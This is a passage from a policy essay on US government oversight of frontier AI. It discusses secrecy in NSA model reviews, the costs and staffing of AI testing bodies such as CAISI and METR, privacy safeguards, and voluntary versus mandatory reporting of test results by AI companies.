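Secrecy is a more serious problem, because outsiders can't check a forecast that rests on classified reports. The government's current system for reviewing models has this weakness. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the National Security Agency's director both sets the secret standard for which models need review and decides which ones meet it. The Federation wants independent research centres that already hold defence contracts and clearances to check the standards, and they could check a standing assessment too. The agency could also publish the probability and the public indicators and keep the rest in a classified annex. But if the probability jumped from 15% to 30% with no public cause,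 China might infer that the agencies had a new source. Publishing six months late would reduce that risk, but would also give companies and the public less warning.

The forecasts would cost little, since ten questions at 50 hours per update would take one analyst's full time. Testing models costs much more. Egan and colleagues estimate $59.2 million a year for CAISI, and Rosen and Covino estimate at least $84 million. Either is about a tenth of one per cent of the national intelligence budget request. METR wanted about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Skilled people may be scarcer than money. Egan and colleagues found that in late 2025 the best-paid post in the government's AI testing budget offered $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work.

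The strongest objection in the United States is that a body set up to watch AI could end up watching Americans. In the example, most of the secret collection is on China, and the American side of the comparison needs only public test results. A question about unreleased American models would be harder, because the analyst would need private information from companies. Hersman would exclude user logs, keep her centre separate from police work and foreign spying, and stop regulators from using what companies share to punish them. These limits would also make companies more willing to cooperate. Egan and colleagues write that one developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation.

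If regulators can't act on what a company shares, the company can report a serious danger and face no consequences for creating it. Egan and colleagues would start with voluntary sharing and prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing if voluntary sharing fails. Biden required some reports in 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, and critics said he had stretched it too far. Congress could pass a narrower reporting requirement that covers test results and serious incidents but not customers' conversations. Companies would lose some secrecy, and the government would no longer depend on their goodwill to learn what their most capable models can do.
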